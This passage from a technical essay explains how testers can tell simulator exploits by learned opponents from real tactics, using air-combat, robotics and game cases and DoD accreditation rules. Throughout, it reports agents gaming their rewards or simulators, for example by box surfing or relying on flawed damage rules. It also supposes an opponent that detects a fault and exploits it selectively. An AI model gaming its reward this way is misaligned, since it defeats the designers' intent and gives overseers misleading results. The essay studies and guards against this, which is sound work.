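The feature first named as the cause is a guess. Some of the evolved oscillators stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, so they seemed to depend on the iron. But Bird and Layzell report that the circuits worked again after they were reloaded onto the board, whether the iron was on or off. The circuits failed if the computer set the board's switches in a different order, so they probably depended on a starting condition, such as a stored charge.

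The researchers had a clearer result with circuits that stopped working when they unplugged the oscilloscope they were using to measure the output. The circuits worked in a simulation with a resistance in place of the oscilloscope. Removing a suspected cause and then restoring it is much more convincing than only removing it. If an opponent stops winning when engineers correct the gun model, they should restore only the old damage rule and check that the wins return.

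A correction can also change more than the exploit. In their study of objects flying out of containers, Zhou and colleagues tried applying their cap on separation speed throughout each episode. On one task, the success rate of the robot-control model LingBot-VA fell from 90% to 50%, although only 2 of the 20 episodes had contained an ejection. A tester might have concluded that the model had been relying on ejections, but the cap had changed the task. When the team instead repaired the faulty constant in the collision code, the model succeeded in all 20 new episodes. The repair made almost no difference on 39 other tasks, with 719 successes in 780 episodes compared with 721 before.

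Testers can run the same kind of control with a scripted opponent that doesn't use the suspected artifact. That opponent should win about as often after the correction as before it.

### Reading the results

| Frozen policy after the correction | Retrained policy | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Still wins | Still wins | The win does not depend on this feature |
| Loses | Loses | The win depended on the feature, and training found no substitute |
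| Loses | Wins again | The opponent has adjusted its old tactic or found another way to win |
| Still wins | Loses | Retraining failed, since the frozen policy shows that winning is possible |

If the original and retrained policies both still win, the tactic may be real, or testers may have misidentified the feature being exploited. If both lose, the original win was probably an exploit, but testers should check how long the retraining lasted, because OpenAI's seekers took hundreds of millions of games to learn box surfing.

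Testers can most easily misread a result in which a frozen policy loses after the correction but a retrained one recovers. A policy can fail in a changed simulator just because it learned the timing of the old one. Sun and Tan's air-combat policy went from winning 80% of its fights to none when only the flight-control settings were wrong. Testers therefore have to look at what the retrained opponent does. If it makes the same attack with slightly different timing, the tactic has survived the correction. If it does something else, the original win was probably an exploit, and the new tactic has to go through the procedure from the start because it may exploit a different error.

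Varying the feature in both directions also helps. If a weaker gun lowers the opponent's win rate and a stronger gun raises it, the opponent depends on the gun's strength. If both changes lower the win rate, the opponent is probably just sensitive to change.

Retraining adds some chance variation to the win rate. Pope and colleagues tested two versions of Lockheed's dogfighting agent that differed by one day of training. In 300 fights each, one won 185 and lost 69, and the other won 191 and lost 57. Testers should therefore retrain several opponents from different random starting points before attributing a small change in the win rate to the correction.

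### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A simulated armoured vehicle beats the system under test in 80 of 100 fights by climbing a slope that would stop a real vehicle and attacking from the side. Engineers correct the simulation so that the slope stops the vehicle. The vehicle's policy then wins 35 of 100 fights without retraining and 78 after retraining.

For a win rate p measured over n independent fights, the standard error is

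√(p(1 − p) / n),

and the true rate usually lies within about two standard errors of the measured one.

| Test | Wins in 100 | Standard error | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 80 | 4.0 points | 72–88% |
| Frozen policy, corrected slope | 35 | 4.8 points | 26–44% |
| Retrained policy, corrected slope | 78 | 4.1 points | 70–86% |

The fall from 80 to 35 is 45 points, give or take 12, which is too large to be chance, so the old policy relied on the slope. The difference between 80 and 78 is 2 points, give or take 11, so the retrained opponent may have lost as much as 13 points to the correction, or none. To narrow that margin to 3 points, the testers would need about 1,400 fights in each condition.

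If the testers stopped after running the frozen policy, they would report that the weakness was an artifact and that the system wins about two thirds of its fights. Against the retrained opponent, the system wins fewer than a quarter. If that opponent reaches the same side by road, the system probably has a real weakness there, and the original exploit was a sign of it. If the opponent drives through a wall that the simulator doesn't make solid, the weakness is still unproven.

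The standard errors assume the fights are independent. Lockheed's 100-fight evaluations used 50 starting scenarios, each played from both sides. If a tester uses only 10 scenarios and little else varies, 100 fights may provide hardly more information than 10, and the standard error for an 80% win rate would be nearly 13 points instead of 4. Using the same scenarios before and after a correction does help, because testers can then count the fights whose outcome changed.

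### The verdict on the head-on attack

Falco's attack combined steady aim, perfect state information, a generous damage rule and no risk from collisions. Its human opponent, Banger, had trained under peacetime rules. Each of these factors has a different bearing on whether the attack was an exploit or a real tactical discovery.

The steady aim is probably a real advantage, because the simulator's flight model was good. Testers could add gusts and control delays to see how long Falco keeps its nose within 1 degree of the target. The X-62A's live dogfights might have provided figures from real flight, but officials did not say how well the agents aimed.

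Perfect state information is a simulation artifact for any aircraft that relies on sensors. If the target drifts sideways at 100 feet per second during the pass and the sensor data arrive a tenth of a second late, the target is 10 feet from its reported position. At 1,000 feet, it is still inside the cone, whose edge is about 17 feet from the centre line. At 500 feet, where the gun does the most damage, the edge is less than 9 feet out and the agent misses. An agent trained with the delay might learn to aim ahead, so testing only the frozen policy could underrate the tactic. Pope and colleagues left imperfect information to future work.

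The damage rule is the clearest artifact, because it ignored the direction of the shot. A full pass at a closing speed of v feet per second dealt 1250/v damage. Suppose a real gun would do only a fraction k of that from the front, where the target is small. If a healthy aircraft starts with a health of 1, a single pass destroys it only when

k ≥ v / 1250.

At a closing speed of 1,000 feet per second, k must be at least 0.8. If k is 0.5, the closing speed can't exceed 625 feet per second, or about 213 miles per hour for each aircraft, which is far too slow for a normal F-16 dogfight. Halving the gun's effect from the front would therefore end the quick kills at the merge. Falco would often have to win the turning contest that follows, where Banger's standard tactics would be more useful.

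The missing collision rule also made the attack look better than it was. Engineers could add the rule, retrain the agent and measure how much earlier it breaks off the attack. If a commander would risk losing an uncrewed aircraft, the reward should reflect that.

A simulator of wartime combat is right to leave out the peacetime rules, but they matter for interpreting the score, because an autonomous system under test may lack the habits Banger learned by training under them. Falco's 16–4 win over Lockheed's agent, which also attacked head-on, is probably a better guide to a fight against such a system than the 5–0 win over Banger, although both agents used the same flawed gun.

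These effects also interact. For example, a wider spread of shells would make precise aim less important. Testing every combination of four corrections takes 16 versions of the simulator, but 10 are enough to test the original, the fully corrected version, each correction alone, and each set of three.

The reliable one-pass kill was probably an exploit, because it needed a gun that always did full damage from the front. The head-on shot itself may still be a useful tactic, as Banger thought. The public evidence doesn't show how often real shells would hit from the front, how accurate the aim would be with real sensors, or whether a pilot without peacetime habits would lose as badly. Until someone measures these things, testers could keep the attack and run it with both a pessimistic and an optimistic gun model. If the system under test loses only when the attacker has the optimistic model,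 testers could ask for measurements of the real gun's head-on performance.

### Classifying the other cases

| Behaviour | Classification | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Seekers surf on boxes | Exploit | The force that moves them needs nothing to push against |
| Hiders force ramps through walls | Exploit | A solid ramp cannot pass through a solid wall |
| Seekers launch themselves from ramps | Undecided | A real runner also leaves a ramp at speed |
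| Hiders run away forever | Simulator or reward flaw | The world had no edge, and leaving had no penalty |
| Aircraft dives to escape a missile | Probably a real tactic | Thicker air slows a real missile too |
| Tanks cross impassable ground | Exploit | The real ground would stop them |
| StarCraft units leave the area of control | Exploit | The surrounding software gave them a better commander |
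| StarCraft agents let shields recover | Reward flaw | The rule worked correctly, but the score rewarded repeated damage |
| Doom player makes fireballs vanish | Exploit | The real game has no such effect |
| ANYmal policies walk only in rebuilt simulators | Probably an exploit | They fell in all 80 episodes in a separate physics model |
| Evolved circuit amplifies radio signals | Real effect, reward flaw | Radio waves existed, but the circuit did not oscillate |
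| AlphaGo plays Move 37 | Real discovery | The practice game and the match had the same rules |

Among the simulated cases in the table, Doom has the strongest evidence, because the researchers could run their policies in the game that the learned simulator imitated. Some of the other verdicts, like the one on box surfing, depend on what the simulated agent represents. A vehicle with wide tracks might cross ground that stops a tank. Testers should write down what the opponent represents before they judge its behaviour. Otherwise they could defend almost any exploit by imagining a machine that could do it.

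### When a second simulator shares the error

*UniLab* (2026), a paper on a robot-training system, provides a useful model for a cross-simulator test. It describes policies trained in each of two simulators and then run in both, with 100 episodes per combination. Each policy is scored using the reward settings from the simulator it trained in, so a change in score reflects the move and not a different scoring rule. Testing in both directions helps to interpret a failure. If opponents trained in simulator A lose in B, B may simply be harder, but that explanation is less likely if opponents trained in B win there easily.

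Two simulators can produce the same error because they share a component. The robot benchmarks RoboTwin and RoboDojo run on different simulators, SAPIEN and Isaac Sim, but both simulators use the PhysX engine, and Zhou and colleagues found objects flying out of contact in both benchmarks. A tester who moved a policy from one to the other might have taken the second ejection as confirmation that the first was realistic.

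The team also placed a can in 300 resting positions inside a basket. With RoboTwin's settings, PhysX threw the can out from 91% of them. MuJoCo, another physics engine, did so from 5% with its default settings, but from 42% when the team made it correct overlaps faster. Changing the engine may not fix the problem if the new settings reproduce the same behaviour.

In air combat, the AlphaDogfight simulator, BVR Gym and BVR Sim all use JSBSim's flight model, so they can share its errors. Even simulators with no code in common can share a mistake, for example if their designers took a missile's range from the same public estimate.

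A second simulator is also expensive. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (2026), a paper on training robots in simulation, reports that teams often concentrate on a single "validation sim" because small differences between models can greatly affect how well a policy transfers to hardware. Once that simulator is mature, supporting another often costs too much. Testers may instead be able to replace just the part they suspect. For the head-on attack, they could recalculate the hits from the recorded flight paths with an independent gun model, then retrain the opponent only if the results differ.

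### When experts reject something new

Experts can dismiss a sound tactic because they associate it with bad players. The poker program Libratus sometimes bet around $10,000 when the pot held only $100. Its developer Noam Brown says, in an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, that many top players had ignored such bets because weak players made them for no good reason. After Libratus beat leading professionals in 2017, bets much larger than the pot became more common in high-stakes games.

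Experts may also understand a tactic but dislike its risk. Diplodocus, an agent from Meta for the strategy game Diplomacy, often played Germany as a naval power, which left its western border weak. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player, told Dharna and colleagues that the opening was extremely effective and would probably improve his average results. He still doesn't play it in full, because he hates the thought of throwing away a game he could otherwise do well in. A pilot may object to a near-collision for a similar reason, so the objection is weak evidence about whether the attack would work.

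Testers can learn more from experts by asking which part of a tactic a real aircraft could not do than by asking whether they would do it, because experts may answer the second question based on habit and risk. Engineers can check a specific physical objection. For example, if an expert says that a missile could not turn so sharply after a long flight, engineers can compare its speed and turning rate with test data. If no expert can name a specific problem, testers should keep investigating the tactic and not count it as an exploit merely because it looks wrong.

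Expert approval has limits too, as with the Brazilian pilots, who could not judge the missiles from a recording.

### When the better simulator is wrong

A more detailed model does not necessarily give a better answer about a particular tactic. A detailed missile model with the wrong drag figure can be less accurate than a simple table of measured ranges. A simulator whose results partly match reality can also still have artifacts. On RoboDojo, the simulated and real-robot rankings of eight robot-control models had a correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the episodes with artifacts did not change that figure.

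Their repair of PhysX has better support. The repaired engine ranked five models in the same order as a real robot did, while the original engine wrongly put HyVLA first. But small differences in such rankings can be misleading. In the repaired engine, LingBot-VA succeeded in 98 of 100 episodes and HyVLA in 94, but HyVLA then succeeded in 196 of another 200, which is also 98%.

A detailed simulator can also fail to reproduce something that works in reality. To find out how their evolved oscillators worked, Bird and Layzell built a simulation that included all the stray capacitance they expected in the physical circuit. They report that the simulated circuits did not oscillate, although the real ones did.

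## Repairing the simulator, limiting the opponent and accrediting the test

Testers who find an exploit can repair the simulator, penalize the behaviour, limit the opponent's actions, randomize the simulator's settings or degrade the opponent's sensors.

| Remedy | How it works | When it fails | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Removes the artifact | Nobody knows the correct behaviour | Engineering time and fresh validation |
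| Penalty | Lowers the reward for a behaviour | The exploit earns more than the penalty takes away | May remove a valid tactic |
| Action limits | Keep the opponent to motions that the simulator models well | Permitted actions still lead to badly modelled situations | Exclude real tactics beyond the limits |
| Domain randomization | Makes the artifact unreliable | Every sampled setting contains the fault | Longer training, and experts have to choose realistic ranges |
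| Sensor noise and delay | Take away perfect state information | The exploit needs no precise information | Measurements of real sensors |

### Repairs and penalties

The evidence is strongest for repair. Zhou and colleagues' correction to PhysX stopped the false ejections and barely affected other tasks. They knew what the right answer was, because two objects either overlap or they don't. To correct the AlphaDogfight gun in the same way, engineers would need data on how often real shells hit from the front. After any repair, they also have to retrain the opponent in the new version of the simulator and look for the next exploit. If they can collect real data, they can automate part of that search by training the simulator against a policy, as Dann and colleagues did.

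Penalizing an exploit is easier than correcting the simulator because nobody has to know the right physics. OpenAI's boundary penalty in hide-and-seek was low-risk, since the hiders had no good reason to leave the play area. Penalties are riskier when the behaviour would also work to some extent in reality. Suppose a head-on attack truly wins 55% of fights and the best alternative wins 50%, but an error in the simulated gun raises the head-on attack's win rate to 90%. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss nothing, the penalty has to exceed 0.40 points per fight to make the opponent give up the attack. The attack's true advantage is only 0.05 points, so the same penalty also removes the best real tactic. If engineers later correct the gun but forget to remove the penalty, the opponent still won't use the attack.

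Penalizing unusual play would be worse. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver on AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that taught itself the standard corner sequences of Go, then dropped some of them for its own, which top players now study. A penalty for leaving known sequences would have prevented it from finding the new ones. Penalizing a quantity that should be zero in any realistic fight, such as the unexplained energy in an aircraft's log, is safer, although an agent may then find an error that the check doesn't measure.

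### A robotic fish with a limited stroke

*All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich, provides the clearest recent evidence on action limits. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation to steer a soft robotic fish towards a target. A single motor pulls two tendons that bend the fish's plastic tail from side to side.

Their simulator calculates the force of the water from the fish's speed at that instant and keeps no record of the wake. For a tail that swings with amplitude A at frequency f,

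v = A × 2πf, and thrust is proportional to v².

A swing of 30 degrees at 1.3 beats per second gives the same v as a flutter of 3.9 degrees at 10 beats per second, so the model predicts the same thrust for both. A real fish gets its thrust from large strokes that shed vortices, which this model leaves out. When the policy controlled the motor directly, it settled on the flutter. Capping the motor speed did not help, because the policy reached the same speed with smaller, faster strokes.

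The researchers therefore stopped the policy from controlling the motor directly. Instead, the policy output six numbers (a frequency, a centre position and four that shape the stroke), which a small program called a trajectory generator turned into a smooth, repeating motion. The researchers capped the frequency at 4 hertz (cycles per second), the top of the range in which they had fitted the fluid model to recordings of the real fish. The simple model then had to be right only for strokes that the generator could produce.

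To check whether each policy stayed in that range, they measured how much of the signal power in the tail's velocity lay below 4 hertz.

| Motion | Share below 4 hertz |
|---|---|
| Real swims used to fit the fluid model | 92% |
| Limited policy, simulated | 97% |
| Direct control through a smoothing filter, simulated, swimming forward | 93% |
| The same, when the stroke reversed | 68% |
| Direct control, simulated | 44% |
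| Limited policy, real fish | 62% |

The limited policy then steered the real fish in an outdoor pool, with no further training. In 22 undisturbed runs, the fish came within 5 centimetres of the target 11 times and within 20 centimetres 13 times. In 8 runs where people disturbed it, for example by prodding it with a stick, it came within 5 centimetres 5 times and within 20 centimetres 7 times. The disturbed runs went slightly better, so the placement of the targets probably mattered more than the disturbance. The researchers placed the targets by hand and do not treat the counts as a general success rate. The fish missed all four targets between 90 and 120 degrees to the side, because it could not turn tightly enough in the pool.

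The real fish also left the fitted range more often than the simulated one, partly because someone had mistakenly set the frequency cap to 6 hertz instead of 4. Correcting for this raises the 62% to 77%, and the researchers cannot account for the rest.

Maloney and colleagues believe that the limit made the transfer work, but they acknowledge that they never ran an unconstrained policy on the fish, so the flutter might have worked in the pool too. The simulated policies had also trained with different fluid and motor models, so comparing them is not a controlled experiment. The policy also transferred despite a large error that the limit was not designed to handle. The simulated motor held its position almost rigidly, with a gain of 800, while the researchers later measured a gain of about 5 on the real one. Constant feedback on the target's position may have compensated for much of this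 error. The study shows that a policy with a limited stroke can transfer from a crude simulator, but not that the limit was necessary.

### Limits on a learned opponent

The frequency cap worked for the fish because the accuracy of the fluid model depended on how the tail moved. A dogfight opponent is harder to limit because accuracy depends on the range, speed, altitude and angle of both aircraft, and the opponent can reach an untested combination of these through ordinary control movements. Testers may have to limit the scoring instead, for example by counting gun hits only at angles for which they have firing data.

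Such limits also hide weaknesses. The fish only had to swim well, while an opponent has to find whatever would defeat the system under test, and a real enemy will not stay within the range for which engineers have data. Testers could therefore train two opponents, a limited one for official results and a free one to search for problems. If the free opponent wins outside the validated range, testers know where to collect more data. The Department of Defense's guidebook on autonomous systems similarly recommends automated searches for conditions where a model's behaviour changes quickly, to help testers choose live tests.

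### When randomization helps

Maloney and colleagues also used domain randomization, varying the fluid coefficients by 20% in either direction and the tail's stiffness by 15%. This can prepare a policy for a heavier fish or a softer tail, but it cannot stop the flutter. If thrust is c × v², changing c changes the thrust of the large stroke and the flutter by the same proportion, so the two thrusts remain equal at every setting. The error is in the form of the equation, which the randomization never varied. The unrestricted policy's 44% comes from simulations with these settings randomized.

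Even when the varied settings include the fault, they have to remove it often enough. Suppose an exploit wins 95% of fights when the fault is present and 20% when it is absent, while an honest tactic always wins 60%. If the fault is present in a fraction q of training fights, the exploit wins more often overall when

0.95q + 0.20(1 − q) > 0.60,

or when q is above about 0.53. The fault therefore has to be absent from nearly half of the fights before training prefers the honest tactic.

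An opponent with a memory could defeat even this. *Reinforcement Meta-Learning for Interception of Maneuvering Exoatmospheric Targets with Parasitic Attitude Loop* (Gaudet, Furfaro and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated missile interceptor trained to adapt, within a few steps, to sensor and thruster errors that vary between episodes. An opponent with the same ability could learn to check for a fault early in a fight and use the exploit only when it would work. It would then use the exploit in the final test if that simulator contained the fault.

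### Realistic noise and delay

Adding sensor noise and delay directly corrects for perfect state information. For the fish, the researchers measured the errors and delays of the real sensors and rounded them up, so that training was never easier than the pool. Gaudet and colleagues gave their interceptor noisy, delayed measurements of the target's direction but not its distance. It performed almost as well as a conventional guidance law with perfect knowledge of the engagement, so realistic sensors need not make an opponent weak. Both results came from simulation.

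The noise has to behave like a real sensor's. Suppose a dogfighting agent receives 50 position readings a second, each with an independent random error of 20 feet. If it can predict the target's motion over half a second, it can average 25 readings and cut the error to 20/√25 = 4 feet, which is accurate enough for the AlphaDogfight gun at 1,000 feet. A real radar's error may persist for seconds, and averaging over half a second would not remove it. Noise also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a simulator flaw that requires no precision, such as a simulated tank's ability to cross any terrain.

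### Verification, validation and accreditation

Someone still has to decide whether an improved simulator is good enough for a test. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61, 2024) divides this work into three parts. Verification checks that the simulator matches its developers' description and specifications. Validation measures how accurately it represents the real world for a specific intended use. Accreditation is the official approval for that use.

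The simulated gun in AlphaDogfight would pass verification if the code calculated damage as the designers intended, but it would probably fail validation against firing data for head-on shots. An official could still reasonably accredit the simulator for teaching agents to fly, but not for estimating how often a head-on attack succeeds.

The instruction gives the Defense Intelligence Agency the final say on whether a simulator represents foreign forces accurately, and makes the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency responsible for terrain. Both matter for a learned opponent that drives simulated enemy tanks. But the instruction has no rule on whether the opponent's trained policy is part of the representation that the Defense Intelligence Agency validates. A simulated tank could have the right speed and armour while the policy uses it in a way no real crew could.

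The instruction recommends the documentation templates in Military Standard 3022. AcqNotes' *Verification, Validation, and Accreditation*, a reference page on defence procurement, lists templates for an accreditation plan, a verification and validation plan, and a report on the results.

Operational tests, which judge whether a system would work in combat, have stricter rules. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.102, makes the standard's outline compulsory for verification and validation plans. It forbids accreditation until engineers have validated the simulator in the relevant part of the operating envelope, the conditions in which the system has to work. They may not validate a simulator with the data they used to build it. They also have to list the conditions they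 will vary, and any factor that is missing or held constant and could significantly affect the results.

The manual distinguishes random uncertainty, which shrinks with more samples, from systematic uncertainty, which comes from a constant error and does not shrink. An exploit creates systematic uncertainty, so a test team that reports only the statistical margin on an opponent's win rate leaves out the larger risk.

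### Where learned opponents fall outside the rules

These rules partly cover an opponent that leaves the validated range. Under Manual 5000.102, testers must discuss results from regions without live data in light of the simulator's limitations, and the lack of data may prevent accreditation there. Testers can still learn something about these regions through expert review, sensitivity analysis or a more detailed model.

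But the manual also requires a list of the test points that the simulator will run. Testers can list the starting positions for a learned opponent, but not the conditions it will create once the fight begins. The manual recommends designs that spread test points across the whole range, but these can easily miss a small fault. If a fault affects 1% of the conditions and engineers check 100 points at random, they have a 37% chance of missing it (0.99 to the power of 100). A learned opponent may then spend most of its fights in that 1%. The manual doesn't require testers to measure how often this happens.

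A companion manual from the same month, the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), or Manual 5000.101, covers AI-enabled systems but explicitly excludes reinforcement learning. The department plans to update it when test procedures mature. The exclusion concerns the systems the department buys, not the opponents used to test them. Still, if engineers trained both by reinforcement learning, the main manual on AI testing covers neither.

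The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) says that a key task for testers of reinforcement-learning models is to detect "reward hacking", in which an agent earns reward without doing what its designers wanted. It also recommends automated adversarial searches for a system's failures, but notes that all the available tools assume an accredited simulator. This is circular if the simulator was accredited without such a search. Testers could avoid this by running a learned opponent before accreditation and treating its exploits as evidence about the simulator.

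The guidebook also calls the reward function the natural measure of a reinforcement-learning model's performance, on the grounds that any better measure would make a better reward. That reasoning fails for a learned opponent, which can earn reward by exploiting the simulator's errors.

The gap is wider for learned simulators. When the guidebook appeared in February 2025, the armed services had published no procedures or standards for validating and accrediting machine-learning models.

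Some of this may change soon. The U.S. Army's *Management of Army Modeling and Simulation* (2025), a major revision dated 16 May, updated the service's own policy on verification, validation and accreditation. As of March 2026, the Pentagon planned to revise its weapon-test policies by the end of the year, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's training university for procurement staff, runs to April 2026 and lists no replacement for either manual. The log may be incomplete, because it omits the September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems.

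### What a test report should record

The Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61 already requires a record of the simulator's version, its intended use, the accreditation criteria, the sources of data and the known limitations. A test with a learned opponent needs more:

- **Version and settings.** Include physics constants, time steps and any limits on the opponent. The fish's wrong frequency cap shows how easily a setting can change between training and use.
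- **The opponent.** Record its reward, the length of its training and what it represents, such as a particular aircraft with a particular radar.
- **The validated range.** Give figures for each important quantity and for combinations of them. Data on high speeds and data on low altitudes do not validate high speed at low altitude.
- **Departures from that range.** Count the fights in which the opponent left it, and note whether it did so before the decisive moment.
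- **Known exploits.** Describe each one, the evidence for it and whether engineers have repaired it.
- **Results with and without the affected fights.**

The share of time outside the range can be misleading, because a brief period can account for much of the damage. In a head-on pass at 1,500 feet per second, an aircraft goes from 1,000 to 500 feet in a third of a second. That is about 0.5% of a one-minute fight, but under the AlphaDogfight damage rule it accounts for 36% of the damage in a full pass.

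Excluding the affected fights also requires care. Suppose an opponent wins 120 of 200 fights. It leaves the validated range in 70 of the 200 and wins 63 of those, and it wins 57 of the 130 in which it stays within the range.

| How testers treat the 70 affected fights | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|
| Accept the simulated results | 120 of 200, or 60% |
| Leave them out | 57 of 130, or 44% |
| Count them all as losses | 57 of 200, or 28.5% |
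| Count them all as wins | 127 of 200, or 63.5% |

The 44% is not a corrected estimate, because the opponent may have left the range mainly in fights where it had a good position, and it might have won some of those by ordinary means. If the simulator is right about the other 130 fights, the true figure for these 200 lies between 28.5% and 63.5%. Testers can narrow that interval with reruns, a repaired simulator or a retrained opponent that has to stay within the limits.

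The public will rarely see such a report in full. Under Manual 5000.102, the Department of Defense protects simulation reports that reveal a weakness an adversary could use. A list of a simulator's exploits may be harmless by itself, but an enemy would learn how to beat the system from the tactics that survive the checks.
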